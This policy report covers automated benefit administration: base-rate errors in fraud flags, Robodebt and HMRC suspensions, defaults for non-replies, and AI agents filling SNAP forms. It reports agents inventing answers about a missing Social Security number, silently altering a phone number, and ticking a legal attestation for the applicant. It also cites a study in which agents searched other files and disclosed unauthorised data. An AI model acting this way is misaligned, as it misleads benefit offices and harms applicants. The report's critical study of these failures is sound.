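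Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce an end to debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Royal Commission found that averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Its final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and a costly failure in human and economic terms. The inquiry also heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a government brief released by DFAT, the foreign affairs department. The rarer fraud is, the larger the share of fraud flags that will be wrong.

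### Why an accurate flag is often wrong

Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit recipients have left the country. A flag correctly marks 90% of those who left and wrongly marks only 2% of the rest. Most buyers would probably call that accurate.

- Of the 1,000 people who left, it marks 900.
- Of the 99,000 who stayed, it marks 1,980.
- It marks 2,880 people in all, and 900 of them have left, which is about 31%.

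More than two thirds of the marks are wrong, because the group who stayed is 99 times larger and even a small error rate produces many mistakes. In general, if $p$ is the share of people who have left, $s$ the share of them that the flag catches, and $f$ the share of the others on whom it misfires, the chance $q$ that a flag is right is

$$q = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The same flag performs very differently as $p$ changes.

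| Share who have left | Correct flags per 100,000 people | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

A vendor who quotes only the 90% has left out $f$ and $p$, the two figures that matter most. The buyer needs both for each group of people the flag will cover. In Northern Ireland, $f$ was much higher than in the rest of the UK because of Dublin airport, and only about 10% of the flags were right.

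HMRC's own flag was better than the invented one. In the pilot it marked 2.1% of claimants, and 2,245 of the 4,262 marks (53%) led to a finding of ineligibility. It wrongly marked about 1% of eligible claimants, compared with 2% for the invented flag. But 53% is probably too high, because HMRC also ended the payments of people who did not reply. An agency that counts non-replies as confirmed cases will overestimate its flag's accuracy, and the error grows when its letters are hard to answer. To measure $q$ properly, staff have to find out where a sample of flagged people actually live.

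A second check helps, but often less than designers hope. In the pilot, the payroll check cleared 527 of the 1,938 people whom HMRC had flagged wrongly, or 27%. If a similar check cleared 27% of the 1,980 wrong flags in the example and none of the correct ones, about 1,440 wrong flags would remain beside the 900 correct ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 31% to 38%. The payroll check can't clear a self-employed plumber, because he isn't on anyone's payroll. His lack of a payroll record is almost no evidence of where he lives, so an agent should not count it as a second sign that he has left.

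### What a flag may trigger

Whether to stop a payment on the strength of a flag depends on what each mistake costs. Let $B$ be the money an agency saves by stopping the payment now instead of asking first, and $H$ the harm of a sudden stop to someone who is eligible. Stopping first makes sense only if

$$qB > (1-q)H, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q$ at 31%, the right-hand side is 0.45, so the harm to an eligible family would have to be less than half of what the agency saves on an ineligible one. $B$ is small because it covers only the payments made while the agency waits for an answer. If the person has left, the later payments stop either way.

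For Child Benefit, $B$ is roughly £170 a month at 2026–27 rates, based on the average family having 1.7 children. If HMRC had given all 9,300 ineligible families a month to reply before it stopped their money, the extra payments would have come to about £1.6 million, compared with the £60 million it says the exercise saved. Instead, HMRC stopped payments first, which withheld about £2.5 million from 14,400 eligible families for each month their suspension lasted.

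An agent can therefore respond to a flag with any step that costs an eligible person little:

1. Test the flag for impossibilities, such as an absence that ended before the child was born.
2. Look for an innocent explanation in records that could contain one, including ferry and train journeys as well as payroll.
3. Ask the person about the specific gap. "We have a record of your flight to Vienna but not of your return. Did you come back?" takes a minute to answer, while a form with 73 questions leaves the person guessing what the agency suspects.
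4. Pass the case to a member of staff, with the original record attached and the flag's measured success rate beside it.

A flag alone should not let the agent suspend or reduce a payment, create a debt, record fraud or require the person to disprove a figure that the agency has not checked. Athow likewise told MPs that the travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry". As with Medicaid renewals, the simplest safeguard is to give the software no access to the functions that stop payments.

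These limits will matter more as flags become easier to produce. Marks told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that HMRC has already embedded AI in the tools it uses to spot compliance risks. A language-model agent could also search thousands of files for discrepancies that no clerk would have time to find. If real cases are rare among those files, most of the discrepancies will have innocent explanations, such as a misdated payslip or a cancelled trip.

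### When to stop a payment first

HMRC's case for immediate suspension is worth considering. It estimates that fraud and error cost Child Benefit £270 million a year, about 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. The obvious alternative, making every family reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, would burden 6.9 million households to find a small minority who are ineligible. Targeted checks spare nearly all of those households. A fraud officer could add that money is hard to recover from someone overseas, whereas HMRC can repay an eligible family in full if it suspends payments wrongly. The National Audit Office criticised HMRC but thinks it should not be deterred from trying new uses of data.

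These are good arguments for using flags, but they support immediate suspension only weakly. At the pilot's 61%, the threshold rises to about 1.6, so the decision depends on how well a family can cope without the money. A household with savings could wait for a backdated payment, but one that uses the money to buy food could not, and travel data doesn't show which households are which. At 39%, the rate in the first rollout, the threshold falls to 0.64.

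Acting immediately is much easier to defend when somebody else may be taking the money. Criminals used stolen data on about 100,000 PAYE accounts to request false tax repayments, and HMRC locked the compromised accounts. Dunton puts the final loss at £56.7 million. Waiting a month for replies would have made no sense, because each new repayment could have gone to the criminals. The lock also protected the account holders and did not cut off a weekly income.

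That suggests freezing only the suspicious change or payment. If someone changes the bank details on a benefit from a device the agency has never seen, an agent could hold the new details, ring the number already on file and keep paying into the old account. If a claim unexpectedly produces a large back payment, the agent could hold that sum for a few days while regular payments continue. Each hold should expire automatically unless staff renew it, so that an unfinished fraud check doesn't in effect close the case.

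## Ask for what is missing instead of guessing it

Asking the person is usually the safest step when a record is unclear, and often when a form has an ordinary blank. Suppose a woman uses an applicant-side agent to fill in a SNAP form that asks whether she buys and prepares food with anyone else. She has told the agent that she lives alone but has said nothing about food. The agent has four choices.

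| What the agent does | What the office receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her | Her own answer | She doesn't reply |
| Leaves the box blank and marks it | A visible gap | The office treats the form as incomplete |
| Infers "no" and labels it as an inference | A probable answer that someone can check | Nobody reads the label |
| Enters "no" without comment | What looks like her own answer | Nobody knows there is anything to check |

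An agency-side agent has the same choices when a file holds three of the four payslips it needs.

The silent guess is the worst choice even if it is usually right. If an agent guesses ten answers and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole form is correct is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So about 40% of such forms contain at least one error, and nobody can tell which ones, because the guesses look like the answers people gave. Labeling the guesses takes almost no effort and solves that problem. Asking the person solves it too, but a question can also cause someone to lose the benefit.

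### What a question costs

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 people a question they must answer to keep their benefit. Fifty of them are no longer eligible, and 20% of recipients don't reply. The agency then closes the cases of 190 eligible people (20% of 950). It also removes at most 50 ineligible people, and removes all 50 only if each of them either ignores the letter or answers honestly. Even then, 190 of the 240 closures, or 79%, are wrongful.

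A non-reply rate of 20% is not pessimistic, given that in May 2026 states closed three Medicaid cases for procedural reasons for every four they renewed by form. The question would remove more ineligible than eligible people only if fewer than 5.3% of eligible people failed to reply (50 divided by 950).

The numbers change if the agency asks only the people whose records leave a real doubt. In the second row below, it asks 100 people, 40 of whom are ineligible.

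| Who gets the question | Eligible people asked | Eligible people lost at 20% non-reply | Ineligible people removed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 950 | 190 | 50 |
| The 100 with a real doubt | 60 | 12 | 40 |

An agent should also collect its questions and send them together, because each separate request can lose more eligible people. If the agency sends everyone a second compulsory letter and loses 20% of those who remain, it will have lost 342 of the 950 eligible people. The true figure would probably be lower, since many of the people who would miss the second letter would already have missed the first.

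Language models make questions easy for the agency to write, but not easy for the claimant to answer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The average follow-up had 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts came from which weeks found no clear difference in quality, and the adjudicators saved no measurable time.

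The tool may still help an overstretched office. In a small set of 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questionnaires the state had actually sent 31% of the time. But no claimant received any of the trial's questions, so the trial can't show how many people would have dropped out because of the longer questionnaires.

An applicant-side agent can usually ask a question much more easily than an agency-side agent can. The woman with the SNAP form is already in the conversation and can answer in one word. An agency-side agent may have to reach her by post, weeks later, so it has more reason to search the records first.

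Some people may also find software easier to answer than an official. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been denied SNAP benefits at least once. Participants expected to speak more freely to an AI system because they would feel less watched. Nine of the ten had a degree and all came from an online forum, so they were probably more comfortable with such tools than most claimants. Jo and colleagues also warn that these systems can add new burdens and that people may trust them too much.

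### Two consumer agents and a SNAP form

*Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a small 2026 trial that provides the most direct evidence on how agents handle gaps in a benefit form. It was run by Propel, whose app more than five million people use each month to check their SNAP balance. Propel's staff gave ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, two products that can operate websites, the details of an invented applicant called Jane Smith. She lived alone, had no income, and paid $1,000 a month in rent from savings. The agents had to fill in the online forms for California and Florida without submitting them.

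Both agents found the right websites and entered most of the details correctly. When Propel hadn't supplied an answer, both generally guessed, even on questions that affect eligibility or the size of the benefit. Neither had a Social Security number for the applicant. ChatGPT Agent wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later, and Claude Cowork wrote that she had applied for one. Both agents made these statements up, and a benefits office could reasonably have acted on either.

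The phone number Propel supplied had an extra digit. ChatGPT Agent cut it to ten digits without comment. Claude Cowork noticed the mistake but cut the number anyway. With a real applicant, the office might have called a stranger for the interview and then denied the claim because the applicant missed it. Both agents also ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement.

Both products did stop to check some details, but unpredictably. ChatGPT Agent asked about the flat number in the address, and Claude Cowork pointed out that the balance on a bank statement differed from the one on the form.

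Propel calls the trial exploratory and says it was not a reproducible evaluation. The company also builds benefits tools and is promoting a standard for agents like these, so it stands to gain from its conclusion that general-purpose agents fall short but specialised ones could help millions of families. The errors are still specific enough to be useful, and anyone can repeat the test on a newer product in an afternoon.

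### Do newer agents ask?

Later tests of newer models, though not on benefit forms, suggest that agents still ask less often than they should. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model plays users who have different habits and leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases.

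On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked something in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A benefits agent should therefore have a review step built in, because a tired applicant will often say "just do it".

Asking doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent could have asked, "The site only has figures for 2024. Will those do?" A benefits agent can also include what it already knows in its question, such as "We have your payslips for January and March. Can you send February's?"

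*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) on 48 computer tasks with parts of the instructions made vague or removed. Across 20,160 runs, how often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. When information was unclear or missing, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. So an agency can't predict how often a product will ask for missing information just from knowing which model it uses.

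Agents rarely asked about limits on what they were allowed to do. When Huang and colleagues removed those limits from the instructions, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but none of the completed runs respected the missing limits. The test was harsh, since nobody had told the agents that the limits existed. Still, a completed task looks like success in a vendor's report. If an agent must never state a person's immigration status without evidence, the designer has to write that rule down and enforce it in code.

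An agent may also act on the wrong person's file. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on vague instructions for running computer systems, and found that ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake would do wider damage had little effect on their behaviour. The same problem could arise in a benefits office if an agent were told to close "the Garcia case" when there were two cases under that name.

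Agents that don't ask can at least state their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. Models' descriptions of how they usually behave matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the measures. A buyer should therefore check how an agent handles missing information instead of relying on its own description.

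Training is one likely cause of the guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Further training to reason step by step made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. Those models are now old. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models distinguish internally between problems they can and can't solve, but fail to say when they can't solve one. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reported the improvement named in its title, so developers may be able to reduce the guessing through training.

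They can also train agents to ask. *Fara-1.5* (2026) shows an agent filling in a feedback form with a required comment that the user had not supplied. The agent asked for the comment, entered the reply word for word, and submitted the form without asking for permission again, because the user had already given it. This one published example doesn't show how often the agent gets it right, but a benefits agent should do much the same, except that a benefit form also needs a signature. *FormGym* (2025), an earlier form-filling test, gave agents all the answers, so it couldn't test whether they would guess.

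### Rules that cannot run without an answer

A designer can also take the decision to ask away from the language model. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, built a test called BeNYfits from the plain-English rules of 82 benefits and services in New York City. An agent questions a simulated household and then decides which programmes it qualifies for. Their own agent, ProADA, works like this:

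1. Before the conversation, a language model turns each programme's rules into a short computer program. Its instructions forbid default values.
2. The agent runs the program on an empty record.
3. When the program needs a fact that the record doesn't contain, it stops with an error that names the missing item.
4. A language model turns that item into a question and converts the reply into one of the permitted values.
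5. The agent runs the program again, and repeats the process until it gets a result.

In simplified form, one youth training scheme accepts people who are not working and have registered for military service if the law requires it. They must also be homeless, have been in foster care or receive SNAP. If a young man says that he was in foster care, he meets that last condition, and the computer program doesn't ask about SNAP. If he hasn't answered the question about work, the program can't finish. It can't treat the blank as "no", which could happen to the delivery driver in Tulsa.

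Toles and colleagues scored the agents with a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's "eligible" verdicts that are right, and recall $R$, the share of truly eligible cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Method, early 2025 | Average F1 | Average number of questions and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o reasoning in words | 35.7 | 15.8 |
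| ProADA with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o alone asked almost as many questions as ProADA but did no better than chance, often because it stopped asking before it had enough information. The comparison was a little unfair, because the prompts for the ordinary agents told them to make their best guess if eligibility was unclear. Both scores are out of date, since current models are far more capable, but ProADA's was never good enough for real decisions. On the households meant to resemble the city's population, it missed a third of the programmes people qualified for.

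ProADA's method remains more relevant than its scores. An official can read the program and test it before anyone uses it, which is hard to do with a model's internal reasoning. The main weakness is that ProADA couldn't handle "I don't know", a very common answer in a benefits office. A real system needs to accept "unknown" as a value and have a next step, such as checking another record or leaving the question for a caseworker. An error in the program also affects every user, as it did with the Dutch student grants software.

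### What a conversation adds

Many people will use a chatbot for advice before they touch a form. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests this with 459 SNAP scenarios, half of which it uses for its published scores. One model answers, another plays the client, and a third marks the conversation against criteria that SNAP experts have checked. The score is the share of criteria met. In June, Vals AI compared four set-ups and found these averages:

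| | One answer only | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| With web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone added 24.5 points, and web search alone added 4.5. Vals AI compares the conversation to a good eligibility interview, where a caseworker gets a better result by asking more and better questions.

The figures don't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the model gives a long answer and the simulated client then asks five follow-up questions. The client's briefing for that case also lists points that a good answer should cover, so the client's questions could steer the model towards them. Some of the 24.5 points must come from the model's questions and some from the client's, but the published averages don't separate them. *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with information removed, uses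 a more direct measure, the improvement in performance per question the agent asks.

By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and Wonder Full with 73.8%. The best score in the June study was 68.1%. Opus 5 still missed nearly a quarter of what experts thought a reliable answer should contain. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, about ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The marking is imprecise, since the judge agreed with human experts on only 81% of the criteria they both marked.

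Vals AI's experts noticed that models struggled most when the answer depended on a local office's practice, such as how to rebook a missed interview. Asking the client more questions won't help, because she doesn't know either. The agent should say it doesn't know and give her the office's number.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version contained the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In the October version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

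This is sensible advice, but "when appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the model. OpenAI also describes the behaviours in this part of the document as defaults that won't suit every user or context, so a product built on the model may behave differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) likewise sets out objectives for the company's models and mentions work to evaluate how best to meet them. A state agency can't learn from either document what an agent will do with a blank Social Security number. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both filled the blank with a made-up number.

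An agency or vendor should therefore write its own list of answers that the agent may never infer. The list would probably include income, identity numbers, immigration status, disability and who lives in the household. The agent can infer other answers, such as a postcode from a street address, if it labels them as inferred, and this saves the person a question. Both agents in Propel's trial worked out the postcode, and Propel rightly counted this in their favour.

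### Ask only what can change the outcome

Software can test whether a question is worth asking. Let $x$ be everything the agent knows, $u$ the missing answer and $f$ the result of applying the rules. The agent should ask about $u$ only if two possible answers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, would give different results:

$$f(x, u_1) \neq f(x, u_2)$$

Suppose a mother's Medicaid renewal is due under the work requirement. The records show that her son is nine, so the requirement doesn't apply to her. The agent can run the rule with 0 hours of work and again with 100, get the same result, and conclude that it doesn't need to ask how many hours she works. If several answers are missing, it has to try the possible combinations, because one missing answer may matter only when another has a particular value.

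The result has to include more than eligibility. A phone number doesn't affect whether Jane Smith qualifies for SNAP, but a wrong one could still cause her to lose the benefit. The result also has to include the size of the payment and the date of the next check.

People who have already lost a payment often most need to know which single item is missing. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two tests in 2025 with about 2,300 users whose expected deposit had not arrived. Many people in that position reapply, which starts a new 30-day wait, when submitting a late report or a missing signature would have been enough. One test led people through fixed questions to the likely problem, and the other used a chatbot. In randomised comparisons, people who got the help received their next deposit sooner and were more likely to have their benefits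 restored in the same month. Propel calls the gains modest but gives no figures.

### Record where every answer came from

The agent should store a source next to each answer. For Jane Smith, part of the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,000 a month | Her message | None |
| Postcode | Filled in | Inferred from her address | She confirms it |
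| Phone number | Blank | She gave 11 digits | Ask her |
| Social Security number | Blank | Not supplied | She enters it herself |
| Buys food with others | "No", as a suggestion | Inferred from "live alone" | Ask her |

Separate software can use this record to check the form just before submission and remove any answer that has no acceptable source. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The agents in the study often met a required box that the user's information couldn't fill, and many searched other files and accounts they could access. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%, and some of the information was about other people. A benefits agent could similarly copy a flatmate's income from a payslip in a shared folder.

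When the agents were told to use only authorised sources, they still disclosed information in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of tasks. Checking each field just before submission removed more than 96% of the disclosures without lowering the completion rate any further. Cheong and colleagues didn't test benefit forms or the newest models, but their result fits the rest of the evidence that a check in code is more dependable than an instruction to the model.

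Leaving blanks at the start of a SNAP claim is less risky than many designers assume, because an application with only a name, address and signature is legally valid and sets the filing date. A caseworker who sees a blank can ask about it at the interview, but has no reason to ask about a guess the agent has filled in. A blank can still lead to a request for documents, and the claim can fail at that stage, so the agent should ask the applicant before leaving anything blank whenever it can.

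### Leave the signature to the person

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* compares agents with three kinds of human helper. Assisters explain a programme and help prepare the form, preparers are legally responsible for what they submit, and representatives act in the applicant's place. Propel argues that agents should be assisters, because under US law software can't bear legal responsibility. It proposes four principles:

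- Identify applications that an agent helped to prepare, and track how they turn out.
- Don't sign for the user.
- Let users keep control of their accounts and withdraw the agent's access.
- Have users review anything that may affect their eligibility or payment.

These are good rules, but Propel's wording on signatures allows an agent to tick the box for a legal statement if the user also sees the full text. People routinely scroll past such text, and if the agent ticks the box, they lose their last chance to stop. It would be safer for users to tick the box themselves. This also fits the findings of *Are We There Yet?* (2026), in which blind computer users wanted agents to confirm assumptions before any step that is hard to undo. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

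This can go badly, as it did in 2015 with the tax software TurboTax. Its maker, Intuit, had added a free feature, Benefit Assist, that used people's tax information to check whether they might qualify for SNAP and then sent applications to the states. According to Propel, Intuit faxed the applications and named itself as the applicants' authorised representative, and some applications contained nothing but symbols.

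USDA's *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) said that states had to process any application with a name, address and signature. If any of these was missing, the department strongly encouraged states to contact the person and offer another way to apply. The department also said it had no power to make Intuit change or stop the TurboTax feature.

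Intuit stopped sending applications on 30 January. According to *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), the state found a week later that TurboTax was instead sending users to the state's own website without its knowledge. The benefit amounts that TurboTax showed also appeared to be wrong. Some households already receiving SNAP trusted the amount on the screen over their caseworker's figure and applied again to get it. Intuit later released Benefit Assist as open-source software for states and charities to improve.

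The applicants had signed with a mouse or a finger, according to USDA, which accepted the signatures as valid. But a signature on a screen doesn't show that the person saw what the office would receive, and nobody would knowingly sign a page of symbols. Before asking for a signature, an agent should show the finished form exactly as the office will receive it, with the blanks and inferences at the top. If the person can't answer everything that day, she can sign a short SNAP application with her name and address, keep her filing date, and address the blanks at the interview.

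## Decide what happens when the deadline passes without an answer

Some people will not answer even a short question sent to the right address. When the deadline passes, the agency knows little more than it did before it asked. The person may have left the state, be in hospital, or have set the letter aside. The system still has to do something with the case, and most procedures use one of five defaults.

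| Default | Cost to an eligible person | Cost to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Close the case | The benefit, until a new application succeeds | Processing that application |
| Suspend payments but keep the case open | The benefit, until she replies | Working out and paying the arrears |
| Continue for a fixed time | Nothing, if she replies before it ends | Payments to ineligible people during that time |
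| Continue and recover later | Possibly a debt | Overpayments it never gets back, and the cost of collection |
| Refer the case to a member of staff | Little, if someone acts in time | Staff time |

Suspension can be a fair compromise for a cash benefit, since the agency can pay the arrears once the person replies. It works much less well for health insurance, because back-dated coverage can't undo a scan cancelled during the suspension. A closure can work like a suspension if it is easy to undo. In 2023, Missourians who lost Medicaid had 90 days to send in the missing papers and get their coverage back, according to KRPS's *Paperwork issues meant over 16,000 Missourians lost Medicaid coverage in July* (2023).

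Continuing the benefit and recovering any overpayment later suits cases where the agency eventually learns whether the person was eligible. If it never learns, it can recover the money only by treating silence as proof of overpayment, which is how Michigan and Australia created false debts. Referring the case to staff works only if the benefit continues while the case waits.

### When closing makes sense

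Let $p$ be the chance that a silent recipient is eligible, $W$ the cost of wrongly continuing an ineligible person's benefit, and $L$ the cost of wrongly closing an eligible person's case. Over many silent recipients, closing costs an average of $pL$ per case and continuing costs $(1-p)W$. Closing is cheaper only if

$$pL < (1-p)W, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{W}{W+L}$$

Suppose the agency pays $300 a month and would continue for two months, so $W$ is $600. A wrongful closure costs $3,000 in unpaid bills, missed treatment and the work of a new application. Then

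$$\frac{600}{600+3{,}000} \approx 17\%$$

The agency should close these cases only if fewer than about one in six of the recipients who don't reply are eligible. This threshold depends heavily on the amounts used, which are invented.

| $W$ | $L$ | Close only if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $3,000 | 9% |
| $600 | $3,000 | 17% |
| $1,800 | $3,000 | 38% |
| $600 | $600 | 50% |
| $600 | $10,000 | 6% |

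Gray estimated that roughly half of the people who lose SNAP are still eligible. If that's right, closing a case when the deadline passes makes sense only if wrongly ending benefits does less harm than wrongly continuing them, which seems unlikely for people who need the money for food.

$W$ is the easier cost to estimate. It is the monthly payment multiplied by the number of extra months, minus anything the agency recovers. In Medicaid, all of it can be wasted, because states that use managed care pay an insurer every month for each member, even one who has moved away and sees no doctor.

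$L$ is harder to estimate, and the new Medicaid work requirement increases it. Many people who lost Medicaid in 2023 bought subsidised insurance on the public marketplaces. But people whom the state finds non-compliant with the work requirement must apply again and cannot get the marketplace's advance tax credits in the meantime, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Nebraska Medicaid Work Requirements Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

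Regaining coverage can also be harder than keeping it. In Nebraska, an existing member needs one month of compliance since the last renewal, but a new applicant needs it in the month before applying. Suppose a man's warehouse job ended in January and his coverage runs to the end of July. His January hours are enough to renew. If the state closes his case because he didn't reply, and he applies again in August, he has to show 80 hours in July. He has none, so he is ineligible, even though he was eligible on the day he lost coverage. A 90-day return rate would never count his closure as wrongful.

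The formula also shows when a phone call is worth making. With the original figures, the better automatic choice costs an average of $300 per case when $p$ is 50%, and $500 when $p$ is at the threshold. Calls that cost $25 each in staff time pay for themselves if they settle at least one case in twelve when $p$ is 50%, or one in twenty at the threshold. Calls are worth much less when the agency is already nearly certain.

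### Would people stop replying?

A fraud officer could accept this arithmetic and still object that the default changes behaviour. If not replying has no consequences, people have less reason to reply, and someone who knows she no longer qualifies has a good reason not to.

The objection is a strong one, and it exposes a gap in the formula. An extension that ends in closure avoids the loss $L$ only for people who reply before it ends. For everyone else it merely postpones the loss. If $r$ is the share of silent eligible people who reply during the extension, the extension is worth its cost only if

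$$r > \frac{(1-p)W}{pL}$$

The answer is very different for the two groups in the earlier example, in which 20% of eligible people don't reply. In the worst case, every ineligible person stays silent and costs $600.

| Whom the agency asked | Silent and eligible | Silent and ineligible | Replies needed to justify two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 recipients | 190 | 50 | 10 of the 190 |
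| The 100 with a real doubt | 12 | 40 | 8 of the 12 |

Extra time is therefore easy to justify after a mass mailing to people the agency had little reason to doubt. It is much harder to justify for a small group with suspicious records, because calling all 52 people who did not reply may cost less than paying them for two more months.

Suppose people in the second group hear that the first deadline doesn't matter, and half of the 60 eligible people ignore it instead of a fifth. Silence is then weaker evidence of ineligibility, since $p$ rises from 23% to 43%. But if the agency still closes every silent case when the extension ends, it wrongly closes 30 cases instead of 12, so a badly explained extension can do more harm than a firm deadline.

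Reminders partly address the objection because they bring in replies without an immediate penalty. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), from a health policy podcast, cites a researcher who found that text messages work as well as postcards and cost much less. Prerecorded calls help a little, while contact with a human works best but costs the most. An agency could text everyone first, then have staff call only the people who still haven't replied.

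It should not expect too much from the texts. In the federal trial of upload links, a personal link cut denials for missing information by about a twentieth. That is roughly the ten replies in 190 that the mass mailing needs, but far below eight in 12.

A single extension with a fixed end also keeps some pressure on people to reply, because the case still closes if they don't, only later and after more warnings. The agency should grant the extension automatically once the first deadline has passed, without mentioning it in the first letter. Each reminder should give the real closing date and name the missing item.

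### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska was the first state to enforce the new Medicaid work requirement, eight months before the federal deadline. About 70,000 adults there are subject to it. Before the launch, *A Closer Look at Nebraska* (Diana and Mudumala, 2026) estimated that roughly 65% of those without dependent children already worked 80 hours a month or attended school. The state did not plan to hire anyone for the extra workload.

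New applicants faced the rule from 1 May 2026. For existing members, the state is phasing it in through June 2027 as their renewals come up, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. The first group had coverage that ended on 31 July. Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Work Requirements HCBS Providers Update*, a briefing for care providers, sets out most of the procedure for a renewal:

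1. Ninety days before coverage ends, the state searches the past 12 months of medical claims for signs that the member is medically frail. Eligibility workers get a report on those who meet the criteria. A diagnosis is not always enough. The state also looks for signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair.
2. The state checks its other records for one month since the last renewal in which the member complied or was exempt. The quickest test is an income of at least $580.
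3. If the records don't settle the case, the state writes to the member, who has 30 days from receipt to respond.
4. To prove work, the member must send original evidence of hours or self-employment. For volunteering, education and many exemptions, the state accepts a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. Someone who declares that she is medically frail describes her condition and gives her doctor's phone number, but the state does not ring the doctor.
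5. If no answer comes, the state may close the case. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs that staff review every denial several times before it goes out.

The letter in step 3 is better than some in earlier sections. Nebraska DHHS's *Verification Request* (2026), a sample dated 20 May, gives a due date of 24 June and clearly warns that coverage "will be denied or closed" without a reply. It also reminds people that the department must help them get proof.

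But the only missing item the sample lists is "Medicaid Work Requirements Compliance", followed by a general description of the rules. A member who earned $540 in her best month would not learn that the state had already found that income and that she was $40 short. The sample also asks for activities in the month before an application. If members at renewal get the same wording, some will wrongly conclude that only last month counts. Federal guidance does not let a state choose which months count for someone already enrolled, according to *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements*, a summary by NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies.

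### The first results

By late July, Nebraska could confirm about 74% of members from data, without asking them for anything. Gonshorowski said this was the number he was proudest of. The state owns its eligibility system, so he did not need a vendor's help to set up the income test.

Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 of the others lost coverage or failed to get it. Georgetown CCF is a university research centre that is critical of the rule. *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, a page by the legal advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, divides these people into 557 applicants and 533 existing members, counted through August.

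Of the members who lost coverage, 92% had not provided the information the state requested. Of the refusals that the state clearly recorded as being under the work rule, 84% were procedural. Among the people who kept their coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. Another 2,449 qualified through an activity, and 97% of those met the $580 income test.

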